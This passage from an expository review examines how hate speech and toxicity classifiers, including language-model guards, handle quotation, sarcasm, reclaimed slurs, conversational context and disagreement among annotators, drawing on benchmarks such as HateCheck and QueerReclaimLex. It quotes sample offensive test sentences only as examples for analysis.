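Quotation may be harder because the message can contain a complete hateful sentence, as in HateCheck's "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" The writer also calls someone a bigot, so even the harmless part of the message is hostile. In "No [group] deserves to die", the negation is in the same clause as the violent word, and no complete hateful statement remains. Messages that only refer to hate, without quoting it, caused fewer errors in all three models. Melis and colleagues conclude that the models still rely on specific words or sentence structures. This is plausible, but the quotations also differ from the negations in length and tone, so the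 comparison can't isolate the cause.

The prompts may also have contributed, because they limited the models' answers to 1 or 0. In the earlier GPT-4 experiment, the best-performing prompt let the model reason before answering.

### Larger systems on the same tests

Other results show that the failure isn't universal. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested several moderation systems on HateCheck in April and May 2025. OpenAI's moderation service, judged only on its hate categories, wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless messages and missed none of the 2,563 hateful ones. HateCheck has 173 messages that quote hate to condemn it. Even if all 23 errors were among them, the service classified 150 of them (87%) correctly.

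The four language models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 also did well on HateCheck. At most two of the messages that all four misclassified could have been quotations.

Developers may have trained these systems on HateCheck or similar templates, which would inflate the scores. OpenAI's perfect score is suspiciously good, since some of the hateful messages are misspelled. In the 2024 audit of commercial services, OpenAI's service missed at least a third of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. The company updated its moderation model later that year, but the test itself probably accounts for part of the improvement.

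Tests in other languages are less likely to be in the training data. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) translates HateCheck's templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the groups, and native speakers corrected machine translations. A message entered the main test only if three native speakers agreed on its label and none of them found it unnatural or unclear. The table gives the F-scores of four models and of Google's open model Gemma after further training on labelled social media posts.

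| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma, further trained | 81.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 |

Across the models, direct threats, slurs and hateful swearing caused few problems. Scores were lowest on the two kinds of counterspeech, such as the Indonesian version of "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." The models also did poorly on negated hate, such as a test message urging people not to stand by while members of a group "are getting murdered".

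Further training raised the scores for counterspeech in several languages, but many of the open models remained below chance. Random guessing would flag half of these messages, so a model that scores below chance counts the quoted hate against the person quoting it. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts contained plenty of open hate but too little counterspeech. If so, the remaining errors come from the training examples, not from a general inability to represent quotation. In every language, o3 had the highest overall score of any model without further training, which fits this explanation. But Ng and colleagues discuss counterspeech for the models as a group, so o3's overall lead doesn't show that it handles quotations well.

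### Swearing and innocent lookalikes

Swear words are a simpler case. "Fuck, that was tough" attacks nobody, and the classifiers of 2020 got 98 to 100% of HateCheck's messages of this kind right. The newer models in the study by Melis and colleagues were less consistent, with Mistral wrongly flagging 0.5% of these messages, Llama 5.7% and Flan-T5 26.2%. Flan-T5's result shows that a newer model can do worse than an older one on a problem that seemed solved.

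These tests measure whether a classifier can tell swearing from hate speech, which is easier than telling friendly swearing from abuse. "You absolute bastard, you got us tickets!" aims an insult at a person, so a rule that permits swearing only when it has no target would flag it. A classifier has to use the good news in the second half to interpret the insult in the first. Without the tickets, whether the insult was friendly would depend on how well the two people know each other.

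A filter for hate speech should pass both messages, but one that enforces polite language might reasonably block them, however friendly they are.

Homonyms are words with the same spelling and unrelated meanings. "Coon" is a racist slur, but a Maine Coon is a breed of cat. An encoder can use "Maine" or "cat" to recognise the harmless meaning. Moving opposites apart would not help, because the two meanings of "coon" aren't opposites.

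Systems that can use neighbouring words still misclassify HateCheck's slur homonyms. In 2020, the two BERT classifiers were wrong 30 to 33% of the time. In 2025, Mistral was wrong 4% of the time, Llama 26% and Flan-T5 37%. The differences must come from how these systems learned to use context, or from how readily they flag a message. Llama generally flags more messages than Mistral, which may explain part of its higher error rate.

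Ng and colleagues left homonyms out of their tests because they found no suitable examples in the languages they covered. The number of homonym errors on a platform will therefore vary with the language, even if the classifier is equally good in every language.

### Sarcasm

In the reverse case, the words are friendly or neutral and the message is hostile. Suppose someone sees a refugee family move in and writes, "Oh great, another family of them. Just what this street needed." The evaluative words are all positive, but a reader can tell the writer isn't pleased. "Of them" is dismissive, and "just what this street needed" is a common way to complain.

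The same formula can be sincere. "Oh great, another nurse. Just what this ward needed" probably expresses relief, because hospital wards often need nurses. To tell sincere uses from sarcastic ones, a reader draws on knowledge about the world to judge whether the writer could plausibly mean the words. A classifier that adds up positive words will get the sarcastic message wrong.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that irony is a kind of mention. On their account, a person who writes a sarcastic "Oh great" is echoing what somebody might say or hope, to show contempt for it. Recognizing sarcasm and counterspeech would then require the same skill of separating the words from the writer's attitude to them. But someone who condemns a hateful claim usually says so, while a sarcastic writer leaves the reader to infer the attitude.

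This makes sarcasm hard to test. HateCheck leaves out jokes, and SEAHateCheck uses the same templates, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a classifier handles sarcasm. A tester could build minimal pairs like the family and the nurse, but would first have to check that readers agree on what each writer meant.

### Implicit abuse

Implicit abuse conveys an insult without stating it. HateCheck includes messages such as "If I woke up as a [group], I would kill myself." The only violent word refers to the writer, and nothing in the sentence describes the group negatively. The reader has to infer that the writer considers belonging to the group worse than death. A filter might flag the message because it contains "kill", but it would be right by luck, without detecting the insult, and it might equally treat the message as a sign of suicide risk.

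The three models that Melis and colleagues tested missed these percentages of HateCheck's messages:

| Model | Implicit insults | Direct threats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 2.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 28.9 | 5.3 |

Llama's low figure may reflect excessive flagging rather than better understanding. It wrongly flagged 94% of the quotations and 37% of the negated hate, so it seems to flag almost anything that combines a group with something unpleasant. Mistral had few false flags on most harmless messages but missed many insults. Comparing the two on implicit abuse alone would favour Llama because it would leave out these false flags.

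In *SEAHateCheck*, results for implicit insults varied across languages, particularly where the insult relied on a local idiom. Further training made some models worse at recognising implicit insults in Indonesian, though it improved their handling of counterspeech. Ng and colleagues attribute this to training posts with many obvious insults and few subtle ones, which can lead a model to rely more on telltale words.

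They also had a language model write 19,802 longer and more colloquial test messages in the four languages. On these, they report scores of 0.7 to 0.9 for implicit insults and counterspeech after further training, while models without that training often scored below 0.5. However, the messages often didn't test what they were supposed to. When native speakers checked a sample, the average score for matching the intended test was only 0.47 for Indonesian and 0.70 for Thai, where 1 is a perfect match. A higher score on messages labelled "implicit insult" may therefore come partly from messages in which the insult was explicit.

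### Adding a definition to the prompt

If a model misclassifies a message because it uses the wrong concept of hate speech, giving it a written definition might help. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions from research, official documents, social networks and chatbots, and divided them into 14 elements, such as the target, the form of communication and the possible consequences. They combined these elements into new definitions with consistent wording, so that they could add or remove one element at a time.

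Of the two additions relevant here, one states that hate speech can be implicit and can use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The other states that an attack on someone's personality, ideas or opinions isn't hate speech, even if it is offensive. The table shows their effect on two groups of HateCheck messages. The number before the slash is the percentage of harmless messages resembling hate speech (including counterspeech, negated hate and insults to individuals) that the model wrongly flagged. The number after it is the percentage of indirect hate (including implicit insults and hate phrased as a question or an opinion) that the model missed.

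| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 47.6 / 1.7 | 34.8 / 18.8 | 58.2 / 14.1 |
| Definition that mentions implicit hate | 67.2 / 0.4 | 28.4 / 15.7 | 49.4 / 13.0 |
| Definition with an exception for personal attacks | 53.9 / 1.6 | 23.3 / 27.1 | 47.0 / 14.6 |

The definition that mentions implicit hate reduced both misses and false flags for Mistral and Flan-T5. For Llama, it prevented a few misses but added many false flags. The exception made Mistral flag fewer harmless messages but miss more indirect hate, much as a higher threshold would. The same sentence can evidently make one model more accurate but only change how often another flags messages.

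The benefit also varied with the data. On a collection of messages people wrote to fool classifiers, the best definition raised the F-score of all three models by two to six points. On real social media posts, Llama and Mistral did best without a definition, and Flan-T5 gained only about one point. These comparisons favour the definitions because the researchers tried 18 on each collection, and the best of 18 will look good partly by chance.

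None of the added elements explains how to treat a quotation. The definitions do require "malevolent intentions", which should exclude a person who condemns hate, but the models flagged most of the quotations anyway. The prompt that helped GPT-4 was more specific, since it named the distinction between use and mention and gave examples. This suggests that a definition helps most when it addresses the model's particular mistake. Such a definition may not work as well for a small model, and Melis and colleagues did not test this.

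### Retrieving a written policy

A platform's rules are much longer than a definition. Willats and colleagues at Contextual AI built a system that looks up the relevant parts of a policy each time it classifies a message. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model.

The system divides the policy into passages and stores a vector for each. When a message arrives, it searches for passages with similar vectors and ranks them with another model. A language model based on Llama 3.3 then receives the message with the top-ranked passages and returns a verdict, the type and target of any hate, and an explanation. For "Muslims belong in a zoo", it cited the policy's rule against comparing people to animals.

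The search may have trouble telling a hateful message from a reply that condemns it, because both are about the same subject. That need not matter, since both should lead to the same part of the policy. The language model makes the decision, and its attention can connect the writer's disapproval with the quoted insult. But the policy has to explain how to treat a quotation, and the search has to find that passage as well as the one about the insult.

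On HateCheck, the system had an F-score of 0.988, slightly below the 0.996 of OpenAI's service, which received no policy from the researchers. The system wrongly flagged 43 of the 1,165 harmless messages, while OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 23. The paper's count of 171 missed hateful messages must be a mistake, because it doesn't fit the total and the reported accuracy of 98.4% implies about 17.

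OpenAI's service produced 23 false positives when the researchers counted only flags in its hate categories, and 413 when they counted flags in any harm category. Many of the additional flags may have been correct by OpenAI's own rules, since HateCheck's non-hateful messages include violent threats and insults against individuals. An operator who wants to stop only hate speech can avoid most of these flags by using only the hate categories, without changing the classifier.

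The experiment does not show that the policy made the system more accurate, because the researchers did not run the same language model without the policy or with an unrelated one. In-house experts wrote the policy, with detailed definitions and borderline cases, and one of the paper's authors, Bertie Vidgen, also helped create HateCheck. The policy may therefore suit this test better than messages on a real platform.

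The policy clearly made the system easier to adjust. The researchers created 460 new test messages for each of three groups that hate speech rules often leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. They added the groups to the policy's list and left the language model unchanged. The system's F-score on the new messages was 0.972, compared with 0.923 for OpenAI's hate categories and 0.143 for Perspective's identity attack score. If Perspective's definition excludes these groups, its low score reflects that definition rather than a failure to understand the messages, but its users cannot change the definition.

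The system also adapted when the researchers took Trump voters off the list, correctly classifying 97% of the messages about them as permitted, including those that had previously counted as hateful.

But the changes also altered results for groups they should not have affected. With all three groups on the list, the system caught 94% of the hateful messages about Trump voters. When the researchers removed furries from the list, it caught only 86%, and it wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless messages about Trump voters, up from 15%. When they removed homeless people, it caught 85% of the hateful messages about Trump voters. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused these shifts. Because editing the list for one group changed verdicts on another, an operator would need to retest every group after each change.

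## When the meaning depends on the conversation or the speaker

A filter that receives only the text of a message must treat identical messages the same way. "Do it tonight" gets the same result whether it answers someone putting off a job application or someone who has written about suicide.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose that "Do it tonight" is harmful in 30% of the cases in which people send it. A filter that always passes it is wrong 30% of the time, and one that always flags it is wrong 70% of the time. Flagging a random share r of these messages doesn't help, because the error rate is then

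0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r

which is lowest when r is 0. No filter that sees only these three words can get its error rate below 30%.

In general, let p(x) be the share of messages with the text x that are harmful, and m(x) the share of all messages that have that text. The lowest error rate that a text-only filter can reach is

Σ_x m(x) × min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

A text that is always harmful or always harmless adds nothing to this sum. If "Do it tonight" makes up 1% of a website's messages and every other message can be classified correctly from its text alone, the minimum error rate is 0.3%. A filter could then be right 99.7% of the time and still pass every message that uses those words to urge someone to kill themselves.

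The limit applies to yes-or-no verdicts but not to scores. A score of 0.3 for "Do it tonight" would be accurate, and the operator could use it to send the message to a moderator who can read the whole thread. The formula also treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, but a website for people in crisis might prefer to flag the message every time, even though 70% of those flags would be wrong.

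### Labels with and without the previous comment

How much this limit matters depends on how often people need the conversation to judge a message. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured this with 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. Two separate groups of annotators labelled the comments, with three people from each group judging each one. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment in the thread.

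The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labelled 16. The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%, as nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic. One of the 13 contained the questions "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" It looked toxic alone, but the parent comment was about how people might interpret a flame on a gay pride emblem.

The 5.2% is a rough estimate. With only 250 comments, the true figure could plausibly be between 3 and 9%, and two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even if they saw the same thing. The nine-to-four split could also be due to chance. In a larger collection, annotators labelled 59 of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 151 of another 10,000 with it, which is better evidence that context raised perceived toxicity on these pages.

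When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the thread as context, the annotators tended to ignore all of it. So the researchers showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic.

### Why the classifiers did not improve

The researchers then tested whether classifiers did better when given the parent comment. They scored every classifier against labels from annotators who had seen the context. The table gives the AUC in percent, with a range where they tried two ways of adding the parent comment.

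| Classifier | Comment only | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, trained on labels made without context | 56.5 | 56.1 |
| Bi-LSTM, trained on labels made with context | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| BERT, trained on labels made without context | 75.9 | 73.3 to 74.6 |
| BERT, trained on labels made with context | 73.5 | 73.5 to 74.5 |
| BERT, trained on Civil Comments | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Perspective | 79.3 | 81.9 |

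There was no consistent gain. The last two classifiers improved by about three points, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute this to how few comments depend on context. Suppose that a test has 2,000 comments, of which 104 (5.2%) depend on context, and that a text-only filter classifies 50% of those and 95% of the rest correctly. The table shows what happens if seeing the parent comment raises the filter's accuracy on the 104 comments from 50% to 70%.

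| Filter | Right, of 104 that depend on context | Right, of the other 1,896 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 52 | 1,801 | 92.7% |
| With the parent | 73 | 1,801 | 93.7% |
| With the parent, but slightly distracted by it | 73 | 1,782 | 92.8% |

A 20-point improvement in accuracy on comments where context matters raises overall accuracy by one point, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. If the added context also causes new mistakes on 1% of the other comments, the gain almost disappears.

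This explains why overall accuracy can hide a benefit, but it explains the AUC less well. The AUC compares toxic comments with harmless ones, and nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context had not seemed toxic without it. A classifier that used the parent comment well could therefore have had a much higher AUC. A shortage of toxic examples is a more likely reason for the result, since a training set of 6,000 comments contained only about 90 toxic ones and a test set of 2,000 about 30.

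### Finding the messages that need context

A test can reveal the benefit of context if it concentrates on messages that need it. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, which annotators had originally rated without seeing the parent, and had five new annotators rate each post with the parent. For each post they computed

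δ = s_without − s_with

where each s is the share of annotators who found the post toxic. The share stayed the same for 66.1% of the posts, fell with context for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. If each post gets a single label, toxic or non-toxic, the label changed for 5.3%, almost the same figure as on Wikipedia.

Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one, but context mostly lowered perceived toxicity in their data and mostly raised it on Wikipedia. Some of the changes in perceived toxicity are probably noise. If one person in five finds a post toxic whether or not they see its parent, five annotators will all call it harmless by chance about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33).

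The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings made in context. Perspective's error grew as they limited the test to posts whose ratings had changed more, in either direction. Adding the parent post's text clearly reduced the error, but only among posts whose rating had changed by at least 0.2. This fits the arithmetic above, because the benefit appeared once the posts that didn't need context were excluded.

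The growth in error is less informative. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the ratings made without context would have an error of exactly |δ| on each post, so selecting posts with a large |δ| guarantees a large error. Adding the parent comment may also help simply because extra harmless text lowers Perspective's scores. That would reduce the error on posts that people rated as less toxic in context, whether or not Perspective connects the two comments.

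The wording of some posts shows that they need context. A BERT model given only the post predicted, with an AUC of 80%, whether context would change its rating. Xenos and colleagues used the model to pick 250 posts from two million. By a criterion looser than a changed label, 39.6% of these posts were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts. Reading the earlier comment takes time and often isn't necessary, so a website could use such a model to decide when moderators should do it.

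On Twitter, labels changed more often. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, re-examined a collection in which annotators had labelled tweets first alone and then, three months later, with one to five earlier tweets. About 12% of the labels changed, 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. One of the researchers read all 1,070 changed cases and assigned each a reason:

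| Reason for the change | Share |
|---|---|
| The context was needed | 55% |
| The first label was wrong even without context | 21% |
| The second label was wrong, perhaps because the context misled people | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way | 14% |

So context was needed for about 6.6% of the tweets (55% of 12%), close to the figures from the other two studies. One person's judgement is limited evidence, but it suggests that context did not cause nearly half of the changes.

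Many of the tweets that became non-toxic used swear words for emphasis. In one reply to news of a man found inside a python, the writer curses snakes and cheers for mongooses. The tweet's text shows that it is about snakes, so a good classifier could have labelled it non-toxic without the news story.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues argue that earlier classifiers used context badly, often by joining the comment and the messages before it into one text. They report that encoding the earlier messages separately improved performance, and that adding artificial training examples improved it further. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which conversational context improved hate speech classifiers. The failure in 2020 therefore doesn't mean that classifiers can't use conversational context.

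### Reclaimed slurs

Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who wrote the message, which the previous comment may not reveal. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues built a test for this, QueerReclaimLex, in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and kept those that used a slur in a possibly friendly or neutral way but that a classifier had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They then filled the blanks with eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people, ranging from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to words that remain widely offensive.

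Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the sentences, with two annotators per sentence. Each annotator judged a sentence twice, once as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets (in-group) and once as if the author didn't (out-group). They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% from an out-group author.

The definition of harm explains part of this gap. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur as an insult, applied only to out-group authors. An in-group author's post could count as harmful only if it caused someone reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. The annotators therefore applied a rule about speakers as well as reporting their own reactions.

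If the annotators are right, though, the results imply a high minimum error for text-only filters. The label depends on the author for about two-thirds of the sentences (82.4% minus 15.5%). If in-group and out-group authors post equally often, any fixed label for those sentences is wrong half the time, so the filter misclassifies at least a third of all posts. If in-group authors write 90% of the posts, as they might in a forum for transgender people, the minimum falls to about 7%, and the filter does best by passing every sentence whose label depends on the author. An operator could therefore reduce errors by using different rules for different forums, without identifying individual authors.

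Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three older language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). Only 18% of the sentences GPT-3.5 flagged and 19% of those LLaMA 2 flagged were harmful according to the labels for in-group authors. Since 15.5% of all the sentences were harmful by those labels, flagging every sentence would have been nearly as precise.

Telling the models who the author was raised GPT-3.5's F-score from about 0.30 to 0.39 but left LLaMA 2's at about 0.30. When the prompt also included four worked examples with explanations, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 and LLaMA 2 scored 0.53. The models evidently needed to be shown how to use the author's identity, and even then most of their flags were wrong.

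In 464 cases, both annotators thought the text itself implied an in-group author, for example by saying "some of us". The cue is in the text, so the minimum error doesn't account for mistakes here. F-scores were even lower than before, at most 0.24, but they are misleading. The shares of harmful sentences that the models caught are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. With so few, even a modest rate of false alarms produces a very low F-score. On that assumption, LLaMA 2 without help caught 13 of the 15 harmful sentences and wrongly flagged roughly 45% of the harmless ones. With the author's identity and the worked examples, it caught 11 and wrongly flagged roughly 15%. This is a substantial improvement, although 15% is still a high rate of false alarms.

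Without added context, the choice of slur alone also explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The slur's influence on the models' scores fell as the researchers added context.

### Disagreement within the group

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that members of a targeted group often disagree about which uses of a slur are acceptable. They collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word for gay people, the n-word for Black people and the b-word for women. Twenty-one annotators, all from the relevant groups, said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

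The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was at most 0.33 on every question. On whether to report posts by in-group authors, it was between 0.17 and 0.20. For out-group authors' use of the n-word, it was −0.06, but the annotators may still have mostly agreed, because alpha can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. The annotators came from networks for Black, LGBTQ+ and women AI researchers, so a broader group might disagree more.

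Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of annotators who would report the post. The table shows the average difference, so a lower number means Perspective was closer to the annotators.

| Assumed author | n-word | f-word | b-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Out-group | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

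The researchers conclude that Perspective behaves as though authors come from outside the group. But the n-word accounts for all the overall difference. For the other two slurs combined, Perspective was slightly closer to the annotators' views of in-group authors. The comparison also assumes that a score of 0.7 should correspond to 70% of annotators, which is doubtful given how Jigsaw adjusted the scores.

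Some of Perspective's largest errors did not involve the author's identity. For example, it gave a high score to a post that used the British slang word for cigarettes to talk about smoking 20 at once. Any reader who knows the slang can understand that post without knowing who wrote it.

### Telling the filter who is speaking

With access to each author's group membership, a website could allow a slur from one author and flag it from another. In principle, this would eliminate the minimum error on the sentences in QueerReclaimLex, because the annotators' labels depend only on the sentence and the author's group.

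Using an author's identity raises a serious privacy objection, because a website has to ask for it or infer it, and a record of who is gay or transgender can be dangerous if it leaks or a hostile government demands it. Chance and colleagues reject predicting identity to improve hate speech detection, because it would support surveillance. One interviewee told them that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". If this is true, identity information can lead to penalties as well as protection.

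Dorn and colleagues also acknowledge that a speaker's group membership is often hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell from a short text. Even a person who states their identity may not fit the categories. A transgender interviewee in the 2026 study didn't reclaim the f-word because they thought it was for gay men to reclaim. A system with a single "LGBTQ+" category would have treated this person as in-group for that slur.

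Authors could also lie about their identity. Suppose again that in-group and out-group authors post the QueerReclaimLex sentences equally often, and that the website asks authors whether they belong to the group. If half of the out-group authors falsely say yes, the minimum error rises from zero to about 17%, which is half the minimum error without the question. If all of them say yes, the question is useless. Abusers have a strong reason to lie. People who hide their identity for safety may not answer truthfully either, and the filter would then flag their harmless posts.

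### Toxicity as a property of an event

If the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, it may be a mistake to call the sentence itself toxic. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue for this view. They describe an event by three things: the message x, its context C and an audience a, which can be one reader or a community. Toxicity then depends on two quantities between 0 and 1. The first, ν, is how strongly the audience thinks that the message breaks a relevant norm. The second, σ, is how much stress the message causes them. The toxicity of the event is

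τ = g(ν, σ)

where g can be any function that doesn't fall when either quantity rises and is zero when either is zero, such as the product ν × σ. A profane message in Chinese to someone who can't read Chinese therefore has zero toxicity, because the reader notices no violation and feels no stress. For several audiences, the researchers suggest a weighted average:

T = Σ_a w_a × τ_a

Suppose a post contains a reclaimed slur, and ν and σ are both 0.1 for the author's friends, but 0.9 and 0.8 for strangers who find it offensive. If g is the product of ν and σ, τ is 0.01 for the friends and 0.72 for the strangers. T for the same text is then about 0.15 if friends get 80% of the weight, and about 0.37 if the two groups count equally.

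Berezin and colleagues want to change what a classifier's label refers to, which they distinguish from giving the classifier more context. A classifier that receives the thread still predicts a fixed label. They propose testing whether a system changes its estimate of harm when the same words appear in a different context, and keeps it when different words do the same harm. A system should also express uncertainty when it lacks information about the speaker or audience, and keep its estimate separate from the decision to remove a post.

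A filter often has to act before anyone has read the message, so it can't measure readers' stress, and its operator may not know who the readers will be. Berezin and colleagues accept that the audience may be unknown and ask designers to state whose interpretation they are estimating. They also accept that an ordinary text classifier can estimate ν for an assumed context. An operator may therefore end up with much the same classifier as before, plus a statement of its assumptions. The statement is still useful because an operator who states that a classifier assumes out-group authors is less likely to use it in a forum where most authors are in-group.

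A racist post in a forum where every reader agrees with it causes no stress there, so its toxicity is zero unless the designer includes the targeted group in the audience. The framework allows this, but the result then depends heavily on the weights the designer chooses. A group of users could also exaggerate their distress to get a post removed. The paper calls for systems that distinguish real stress from coordinated complaints, but doesn't give a method.

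The account also covers only part of what filters look for. Advice on how to shoplift may not upset any reader, but an operator may still want to block it. The account is compatible with scoring text for toxicity. A text's score can estimate p(x), the share of occurrences in which the message is harmful. This score averages over speakers and audiences, so it is misleading to treat it as a fact about one particular message.

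### Whose judgement counts as correct

To calculate p(x), we must also decide whose judgement of harm to use. Suvarna and colleagues examined this with ModelCitizens, a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Of these posts, 2,520 come from ToxiGen and 4,302 are versions of such posts with an invented conversation around them. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post's toxicity to that group from 1 to 5.

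Outsiders and group members disagreed in 27.5% of cases on whether a post was toxic. Outsiders more often saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

Group membership can't explain all of the 27.5%, because people within a group disagree too. If everyone, regardless of group, has a 30% chance of calling a post toxic, the majority votes of two random sets of three people will differ about a third of the time. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between members' and outsiders' ratings, so group membership does have an effect, but its size is unclear.

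Among the moderation systems tested, Perspective matched the members' labels 58.6% of the time, OpenAI's moderation service 63.6%, Meta's Llama Guard 3 68.7% and OpenAI's language model o4-mini 69.7%. Only about 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a filter that flagged nothing would score about 60%.

Accuracy was lower on the posts with an invented conversation, at 57.3% for Perspective, 61.1% for OpenAI's service and 65.2% for o4-mini. This doesn't show that real context would make these systems worse, because GPT-4o wrote the conversations. Each one also included a reply to the post as well as a comment before it, and a filter that acts when someone posts a message wouldn't have the reply.

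Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on different sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts, again using the members' labels as the correct answers.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Both groups combined | 74.9% |
| Members | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues recommend members' labels as the standard for training. But training on outsiders' labels alone produced eight of the eleven points of improvement, so most of the gain came from training on posts of this kind, regardless of who labelled them. The difference between members' labels and the combined labels is two posts.

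## Filters placed around language models

A company that runs a chatbot can filter the language model's training documents, users' prompts and the model's responses. The model may also refuse a request without a separate filter. A harmful word in a harmless text can cause an error at each of these points, though the mechanisms differ.

### Filters on the training data

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The builders of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, discarded every page that contained a word on such a list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined what the list removed, using an automatic classifier to identify dialects. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations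 were also especially likely to be removed. In a sample of discarded documents containing the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

A word list doesn't use word vectors, so the closeness of opposites can't explain these losses. The list ignores everything around the word.

A developer can instead score each training document for toxicity and remove those above a threshold. Johannes Welbl and colleagues (2021) did this with Perspective's scores in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* and trained language models on the remaining text. The models then wrote less text that Perspective scored as toxic, but they also became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. After strong measures against toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that some output still received. This is to be expected, because a larger share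 of a scoring service's flags are wrong when toxic text is rarer.

Albert Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar losses with several detoxification methods and attributed them to spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering toxic documents out of the training data made models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. This could weaken safety filters, many of which are now fine-tuned language models.

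### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Many guard models write their verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", either alone or within a longer answer. The network processes the prompt, or the prompt and the response, and computes a vector h just before it writes that word. It multiplies h by one list of weights for each word that it could write next. If w_u and w_s are the lists for "unsafe" and "safe", the probability of "unsafe", compared with "safe" alone, is

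exp(h·w_u) / (exp(h·w_u) + exp(h·w_s)) = 1 / (1 + e^−h·(w_u − w_s))

This is the formula for a linear classifier with weights w_u − w_s and no constant. So even a guard model with eight billion parameters ends in a weighted sum and a threshold, usually 0.5. Whether it can tell "kill the process" from a threat depends on how the earlier layers compute h.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue that a much smaller network is enough. Their guard, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, receives the message and the possible labels together and scores all the labels at once. On short texts it takes 26 milliseconds, compared with 85 for ShieldGemma-27B, which answers with one word, and 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which writes a longer, structured answer. Its average F-score on five sets of prompts was 87.7, compared with 88.7 for Qwen3Guard-8B.

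GLiGuard's attention runs in both directions, so "process" can change the vector of an earlier "kill". In a guard that works from left to right, a later word can't change an earlier word's vector, but the final vector can still combine the two.

The paper also shows how a rule added after the classifier can cause false alarms. GLiGuard flags a prompt as unsafe if its yes-or-no classifier does so or if it assigns the prompt to any category of harm. Compared with using the yes-or-no classifier alone, this rule raised the average F-score from 87.0 to 87.7, but lowered the score on an OpenAI dataset from 73.0 to 69.0. The rule can only add flags, so the drop must come from extra false positives.

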